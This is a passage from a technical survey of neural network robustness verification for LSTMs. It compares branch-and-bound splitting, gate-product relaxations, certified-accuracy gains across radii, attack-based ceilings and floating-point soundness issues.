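| 7 | 11 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

With 8 hidden units, splitting recovers 38 of 49 failures at two frames but only 15 of 50 at seven. Across all four widths, it recovers 64% of failures at two frames and 21% at seven. Lin and Hong attribute the decline to error that builds up over time steps, so that a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of it. This is plausible because the network with 8 units has 48 gate products at two frames and 168 at seven, while the method considers only five neurons in both cases.

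Using more frames also makes the attacker stronger, because each frame has its own budget of ε. The total L2 change to the image can reach ε with one frame and 2.6ε with seven. The table does not separate the effect of the stronger attacker from the effect of the looser bounds.

Lin and Hong also report that recovery peaks at around 8 units and tapers off in the widest networks. This is true of the number of failures recovered, but wide networks had fewer failures to recover. The share of failures recovered with one frame rises steadily with width, from 25% to 88%.

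None of these percentages is a certified accuracy. Unless an image fails at the first radius, the unsplit verifier succeeded on it at a radius 0.001 smaller. Its bound is therefore probably only slightly below zero, so a small improvement is enough to recover the image. Splitting may have increased a recovered image's certified radius by only 0.001. It would be more informative to continue the sweep with splitting on and report how much each certified radius changes.

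In plain recurrent networks, too, splitting recovers fewer samples as the number of frames grows. On CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, with 16 units and tanh activations, it recovered 35 of 50 images at 8 frames and 16 of 50 at 32. On digits recorded as pen strokes, with 40 frames and 128 units, it recovered none of the 50 samples with tanh and three with ReLU.

### GenBaB: branch and bound for products

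*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general system called GenBaB. It is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the international competition for neural network verification in 2023 and 2024. α,β-CROWN optimises the slopes of its bounds and uses the multipliers described above.

GenBaB treats a gate product as separate operations: a sigmoid, a tanh where there is one, and a multiplication. In the longer version of the paper, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) give the planes for the multiplication. Here x and y are the two factors after any sigmoid or tanh:

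```
lower:   α (l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y)   +  (1 − α) (u_y x + u_x y − u_x u_y)
upper:   α' (u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y)  +  (1 − α') (l_y x + u_x y − u_x l_y)
```

On each side, the two planes in brackets tie for the least volume, and any α between 0 and 1 gives a weighted mixture of them that is also sound and has the same volume. The verifier tunes the slopes through α and α' to raise the margin bound without losing any local tightness.

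Shi and colleagues choose the split point that minimises the same area Lin and Hong later used, but they extend the formula in two ways. For an operation with two inputs, they integrate over both, so the measure includes the error from multiplication. If a neuron feeds several operations, they add up the losses, which is necessary in an LSTM because the cell state enters a tanh at the current step and a multiplication with the forget gate at the next.

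Minimising this loss during every verification would be slow, so GenBaB solves the problem in advance for a grid of intervals between −5 and 5 and stores the answers in a lookup table. The grid spacing is 0.01 for functions of one variable and 0.1 for products. Building the table took 761 seconds for an LSTM, but the verifier does this only once per network and can reuse the table for any number of inputs.

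To choose a neuron, GenBaB estimates how each possible split would change the margin bound. It recomputes the lines only for the operations that the neuron feeds. For the remaining steps back to the inputs, it reuses linear bounds on the neuron that it saved during the first, unsplit run. The estimate is rough but takes little compute, and unlike an attribution score, it targets the verifier's error.

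Experiments on networks without recurrence suggest that choosing which neuron to split matters much more than choosing where to split it. On six sigmoid and tanh networks, the new way of picking neurons raised the number of verified instances by 2 to 23 out of 100 over an older heuristic adapted from ReLU networks. Replacing the midpoint with the optimised split point then added at most one instance. This agrees with the tanh example above, where the midpoint was nearly as good as the best point.

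### How much splitting adds on LSTMs

Shi and colleagues tested three LSTMs, allowing 300 seconds per instance for branch and bound. The last column counts the instances on which the PGD attack found no counterexample, an upper limit for any sound verifier:

| Network | Radius | Prover | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 7 frames, 32 units | 0.01 | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
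| CIFAR-10, 4 frames, 32 units | 1/255 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 frames, 64 units | 1/255 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

The success rates in the CIFAR-10 rows are better than they look because they cover only hard cases. Shi and colleagues first removed every instance that basic CROWN could verify and every one that the attack could break, then kept up to 100 of the rest. The upper limit of 100 therefore comes from how they selected the instances.

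The digit network is the seven-frame LSTM from Prover's evaluation. Shi and colleagues left out Prover's other networks because Prover verifies more than 90% of instances on them. That rate matches the version of Prover that mixes planes, not the single-plane version, which suggests they compared against the mixing version. If so, α,β-CROWN verified 19 more instances than learned mixtures of joint planes did, even though it bounds the sigmoid, the tanh and the multiplication separately. How well a verifier optimises its slopes may matter more than whether it treats the product as a single surface.

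Splitting itself adds only 2, 4 and 5 instances. GenBaB splits only when the unsplit verifier fails, so these are real gains, but they are small compared with those for Vision Transformers in the same experiments, where splitting raised the count from 1 to 49 on one network and from 3 to 72 on another. Those networks contain ReLUs, and splitting the ReLUs alone gave 47 and 70. Almost all of the gain therefore came from neurons that a split makes exact, which LSTMs don't have.

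Splitting can still help when the activation stays curved on every piece. On a network with sine activations, it raised the number of instances GenBaB verified from 4 to 60. Another likely obstacle in LSTMs is a shortcut that GenBaB takes to save time: after a split, it updates the interval of the split neuron but not the intervals of later neurons. The planes at later time steps must still cover the old, wide rectangles, so an early split cannot stop the error from growing along the sequence. Lin and Hong do recompute the later intervals, which takes more computation per case. Neither paper tests GenBaB's choice of neurons together with recomputed intervals. That test would show how many of the 14 digit-network images that are neither proved robust nor broken by the attack are unresolved because of the shortcut.

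## How tighter bounds become certified accuracy

A tighter enclosure raises certified accuracy only when it lifts some input's margin bound from below zero to above it. For each test input, let b be its lowest margin bound over all rival labels. If a new method raises b by the same amount d for each of N inputs, then

```
certified accuracy  =  (number of inputs with b > 0) / N
gain                =  (number of inputs with −d < b ≤ 0) / N
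```

Every additional input that tighter bounds certify is robust, because a sound method never gives a non-robust input a lower bound above zero. *The Luna Bound Propagator* notes that even small changes in bound tightness can determine whether verification succeeds, but this applies only to inputs whose bounds are already close to zero.

Take ten invented images whose margins, before any perturbation, are 2.1, 3.2, 3.9, 4.6, 5.1, 5.7, 6.3, 7.0, 8.2 and 9.5. Suppose that at some radius an old verifier's bound is 6 below each of these. Its bounds are then

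```
−3.9   −2.8   −2.1   −1.4   −0.9   −0.3   0.3   1.0   2.2   3.5
```

and it certifies four images. A new verifier loses only 4, so d is 2. It also certifies the images at −1.4, −0.9 and −0.3, for a total of seven. The image at −2.1 improves just as much but stops at −0.1, and the four images that already had certificates improve without affecting the score.

Both verifiers lose more as the radius grows. If the new one always loses two thirds as much as the old one, the same ten images give:

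| Old loss | New loss | d | Old certified | New certified | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The improvement d grows steadily down the table, but the gain in certified accuracy rises and then falls. The gain is small at tiny radii because nearly every bound is already positive, and at large radii because nearly every bound is too far below zero for d to make it positive.

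### The gain at different radii

DeepPrism's results for the three-layer image network have this shape. The table compares its multi-plane version with two triangles (the "up" cut) and with sixteen rectangles:

| Radius | Two triangles | Sixteen rectangles | Gain in points | Gain predicted by a shift of 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 99% | 99% | 0 | – |
| 0.008 | 97% | 99% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.011 | 83% | 95% | 12 | 14 |
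| 0.014 | 34% | 83% | 49 | 49 |
| 0.017 | 16% | 46% | 30 | 18 |
| 0.020 | 1% | 15% | 14 | 15 |

The last column is calculated by assuming that sixteen rectangles let the verifier certify each image at a radius 0.003 larger. If so, the new score at 0.014 should equal the old score at 0.011, and it does. The 0.003 increase predicts the gains to within two points at four of the five radii, all except 0.017.

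A fairly steady improvement in certified radius can look negligible or dramatic depending on where a paper measures it, because the gain in percentage points is large where the old certified-accuracy curve is steep. The gain at a single radius depends on both the quality of the method and the steepness of the curve, so it is better to report the whole curve or the increase in certified radius.

Lin and colleagues give the same figures for five other image networks. These are the largest gains from the same change of division:

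| Frames | Layers | Units | Gate products | Largest gain | Radius of largest gain | Two-triangle score there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 32 | 384 | 2 | 0.011, 0.014 and 0.020 | 87%, 70% and 21% |
| 4 | 1 | 64 | 768 | 29 | 0.017 | 33% |
| 4 | 1 | 128 | 1,536 | 19 | 0.017 | 50% |
| 7 | 1 | 32 | 672 | 34 | 0.011 | 37% |
| 4 | 2 | 32 | 768 | 46 | 0.020 | 18% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 1,152 | 49 | 0.014 | 34% |

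The two-layer network's gain is still rising at 0.020, the largest radius tested. Certified accuracy with sixteen rectangles is 64% at that radius, so the gain probably starts to fall only at larger radii.

The smallest network is unusual in that sixteen rectangles hardly help it at any radius. Its two-triangle score falls from 98% to 21% over the tested radii, so many images do have bounds that pass through zero. Having only one layer cannot fully explain this, since the other three one-layer networks gain between 19 and 34 points.

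Ryou and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Prover, where mixing planes at a radius of 0.010 added 2 points with one layer, 19 with two and 30 with three. They suggest that more adjustable weights on the planes give the optimiser more ways to find a combination that works. The number of weights is at best part of the explanation. The smallest network does have the fewest gate products, but the 128-unit network has four times as many and gains less than the seven-frame one. The one-layer Prover result is also weak evidence, because single planes had already certified 89%, leaving room for at most 11 points.

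Most of the uncertified images may instead be vulnerable, in which case no choice of planes could certify them. That would explain why all eight divisions score within four points of each other at every radius on this network, but it would be surprising. Ko and colleagues' attack on an LSTM with the same number of frames and units needed an average change of about 0.25, over ten times the largest radius here. Unless this network is unusually fragile, most of its images should be robust at 0.020. Attacking the uncertified images would help settle the question.

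### The ceiling

At a given radius, and on the same inputs,

```
certified inputs   ≤   truly robust inputs   ≤   inputs that survive an attack
```

The first inequality holds for any sound verifier. The second holds because a successful attack finds a permitted input that the network misclassifies. Computing the middle number is usually infeasible for an LSTM, but a verifier gives a lower bound on it and an attack gives an upper bound.

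For the seven-frame digit network, Shi and colleagues report that 84 of 100 images are certified and 98 survive the attack, so a sound verifier could certify at most 14 more. In a like-for-like comparison, Prover certifies 63, which is 35 short of the 98 that survive the attack. Raising the count to 84 closes 21 of those 35, and that fraction is more informative than the gain of 21 alone.

Comparing results with this ceiling can also expose false proofs. For one image network with nine sigmoid layers, Shi and colleagues list a published result of 96 verified images out of 100, but their own attack breaks eight of the 100. If both experiments used the same network, images and radius, at least four of the claimed proofs must be wrong. A strong attack contradicted RNN-Guard's certificates in a similar way.

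Ko and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (for RNN-Guard) and Shi and colleagues all attack their LSTMs, but only the last two report a share of inputs that can serve as a ceiling on certified accuracy. Ko and colleagues report the average size of a successful perturbation, which cannot be converted into a ceiling at any particular radius because an average of 0.25 can include a few images that break at 0.01.

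The main experiments on Prover, DeepPrism and Lin and Hong's splitting method include no attack, so there is no way to interpret the failures. The certificates still give lower limits on robust accuracy, and two verifiers run on the same inputs can still be compared. But when DeepPrism certifies 15% of images at 0.020 on the three-layer network, the other 85% could be mostly robust or mostly vulnerable. Likewise, Lin and Hong's splits recover 15 of 50 failures on the seven-frame network with 8 units. That would be an excellent result if only 20 of those 50 images were robust at the radius where certification failed, but a modest one if all 50 were.

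A weak attack fools the network on few inputs, so it sets the upper bound on robust accuracy too high and makes the verifier look worse than it is.

A network's classification mistakes can also limit its certified accuracy. At a radius of 0.005, all eight of DeepPrism's divisions certify the same share of images on any given network, and that share ranges from 97% to 100% across the six image networks. If the misclassified images that Lin and colleagues skip still count towards the 100, the uncertified few per cent are probably images the network misclassified. Ryou and colleagues' comparable networks are about 96% to 97% accurate, which is consistent with this explanation.

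### Why a smaller gap can give a worse bound

So far d has been a given. A verifier chooses planes, though, and a better-looking plane does not have to produce a positive d.

Write h for σ(x) tanh(y) with x and y in [0, 1], and take the two lower planes that tie for the least volume, 0.381y and 0.176x + 0.557y − 0.176. Suppose the rest of the network turns h into one of two margins, and x and y can vary independently. The last column uses a flat plane at height zero:

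| Margin | True minimum | Bound from 0.381y | Bound from 0.176x + 0.557y − 0.176 | Bound from the flat plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h + 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | −0.076 | 0.100 |
| h − 0.2x − 0.6y + 0.35 | 0.107 | −0.069 | 0.107 | −0.450 |

Each tied plane is exact for one margin but fails to certify the other, because the first margin is lowest at (0, 0) and the second at (1, 1). Preferring gentle slopes does not help either, since it selects 0.381y for both margins.

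A strictly smaller volume does not guarantee a better result for a given margin. The flat plane leaves more than three times as much volume below the surface as the tied ideal planes do, yet it gives the exact answer for the first margin, where the second ideal plane fails.

Research on sigmoid networks distinguishes neuron-wise tightness from network-wise tightness. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022) points out that tightness at each neuron is neither sufficient nor necessary for tight output bounds. It calls an approximation network-wise tightest if no other linear approximation gives better bounds at the output. *DualApp* (2022) uses the distinction to explain why each neuron-wise criterion gives the best results only on certain networks. Finding the network-wise tightest approximation is a non-convex problem, so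 a search may miss it.

One response is to choose among locally tight lines by their effect on the final bound. Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024) do this for the sigmoid in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*. They derive a formula for the intercept at which a line of a given slope just touches the curve. They then use gradient ascent to adjust the slopes and raise the final bound, clipping every slope after each step to the range in which its line is sound.

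The new bound was tighter than α-CROWN's on 42 of 60 networks with random weights and looser on the other 18. Each network had four sigmoid layers of between 5 and 1,000 neurons. The new bound was tighter on all 20 networks with 500 or 1,000 neurons per layer, but by about 1% at most. It was much looser on some of the small networks, by up to 33%.

Chevalier and colleagues attribute the losses to their input ranges for each sigmoid, which they computed by plain interval arithmetic, while α-CROWN used a more precise method. A line that is ideal over too wide a range can be worse than an ordinary line over the right one. This explanation is convincing for the networks with small weights, where the losses were most common, but the experiment did not give both methods the same intervals, which would have tested it.

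The loose intervals also made the new method faster, with average speedups of 8 to 360 times. However, its percentage improvements don't measure certified accuracy. Improving a bound of −10 by 1% gives −9.9, which still certifies nothing, and a network with random weights has no correct labels to certify.

A later paper, *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026), measures certification directly, as the share of properties verified. Tuning the lines raised that share significantly, more on handwritten digits than on CIFAR-10's colour photographs. The method verified more instances than α-CROWN both before and after tuning, even for GELU, a smooth activation for which α-CROWN has custom-made bounds. These networks have no gate products, but the result supports judging a line by its effect on the final bound.

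### Why figures from different papers do not form a ranking

The experiments on handwritten digits look alike, but they ask different questions:

| Experiment | Frames the attacker changes | Norm | Images | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues, radius by sequence length | All | L-infinity | 1,000 | Average certified radius |
| Ryou and colleagues, against POPQORN | One | L-infinity | 10, correctly classified | Certified radius for each frame |
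| Ryou and colleagues, by network size | All | L-infinity | First 100 correctly classified | Share certified at 0.010 |
| Lin and colleagues | All | L-infinity | 100 at random, misclassified ones skipped | Share certified at several radii |
| Lin and Hong | All | L2 for each frame | First 50, misclassified ones included | Failures recovered by splitting |

The choice of norm alone can change the meaning of ε by an order of magnitude. If a digit image is split into four frames of 196 pixels each, changing every pixel in one frame by 0.01 gives a distance of 0.01 under the L-infinity norm but 0.14 under the L2 norm. An attacker limited to an L2 distance of 0.01 is therefore far weaker than one limited to an L-infinity distance of 0.01.

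The perturbation norm also affects how tight a verifier's bounds are. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) shows that the tightest linear bounds over a box are not always the tightest over the L2 ball inside it. In the case it analyses, they can be looser by a factor of up to √n for n inputs. A method designed for boxes may therefore do badly under L2 for reasons unrelated to its gate planes.

Small samples also make the figures less precise. For a single score near 50%, the usual 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 50 images, 10 with 100 and 3 with 1,000.

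Two LSTMs with identical dimensions can differ in robustness because of their random starting weights, the order of the training data or the length of training. This may explain much of the gap, noted earlier, between Prover's one-layer scores in two papers. Lin and Hong acknowledge that repeating their experiments over several trained copies of each network would give a better idea of this variation, but none of the main LSTM comparisons does this.

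A fair comparison requires running both verifiers on the same network, inputs and radius. Shi and colleagues did this for the seven-frame digit network, using Prover's published code. Prover verified 63 images, the same number Ryou and colleagues had reported for mixed planes, against 56 for single planes. The match shows that Shi and colleagues ran the mixed-plane version, and it makes their verifier's lead of 21 images over Prover one of the more trustworthy comparisons in the field.

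### Tightening the verifier or training the network

Whatever the planes, a margin bound has two parts:

```
margin bound   =   true smallest margin   −   slack in the enclosure
```

A better verifier reduces the slack without changing the network. Training changes the network, so it can affect both the true margin and the slack. It can raise the true margin by moving the decision boundary away from the training examples. It can also favour weights that keep the sigmoids and tanhs in nearly straight parts of their curves or that pass on less uncertainty between time steps. This reduces the slack but doesn't necessarily make the network more robust.

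High certified accuracy after such training depends on both the network and the verifier. RNN-Guard's certified training is the extreme case. To separate the two effects, one would run an old and a new verifier on an ordinary network and a specially trained one, then attack both networks. Comparing verifiers on the same network isolates the effect of the planes. Comparing attack results across networks gives a rough idea of how much the true robustness changed.

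Less specialised forms of training also affect certified accuracy. Shi and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks on examples produced by an attack, because networks trained in the ordinary way are so easy to fool that they can be verified only at much smaller radii. They also suspect that a lack of robust training explains why splitting added nothing on two of their sigmoid and tanh networks for digits, whose initial bounds were too loose. In the example of the ten invented images, this corresponds to bounds so far below zero that no practical d could raise them above it.

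### What rounding does to a proof

Computer rounding, which the calculations above leave out, can undermine a certificate in two ways.

Rounding in the verifier's own arithmetic can lift a margin bound from slightly below zero to slightly above it, and the verifier then certifies an input without a valid proof. Outward rounding prevents this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the computed interval always contains the exact one. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found slightly altered images that a network misclassified although a verifier had declared them safe. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports such failures inside the certified radius of unmodified test images and discusses interval arithmetic as a remedy.

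The second problem is that the verifier's proof is about the network as a mathematical function, whereas the deployed network is a program that rounds. This problem remains even if the verifier makes no rounding errors. The program's output can depend on the order of addition. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order between machines or between runs.

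In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact function, from practical soundness, which concerns every output the deployed program can produce. They tested verifiers, including DeepPoly and a version of β-CROWN, on networks built to behave differently under different arithmetic. Every verifier missed at least some of these differences. Outward rounding is not enough to prevent this, because it does not cover all the orders in which the deployed program might add. If the program always uses one known order and precision, a verifier that reproduces both exactly can still give a valid guarantee.

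Rounding probably has a tiny effect on certified accuracy for an LSTM that nobody has tampered with. Single-precision rounding usually changes a small network's scores by about a millionth, and by the same counting argument, only inputs whose margin bounds are that close to zero can gain or lose certification. However, the designer of a network from an untrusted source can make a small rounding difference change the answer.

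The LSTM verifiers do little to account for floating-point error. Ryou and colleagues guard against rounding in the speech preprocessing, but they describe no such precaution for the shift that makes each gate plane sound. Rounding that shift outward would keep the planes sound despite the verifier's own rounding, and would barely loosen them. The final guarantee would also need outward rounding in backsubstitution and an allowance for the deployed network's arithmetic.
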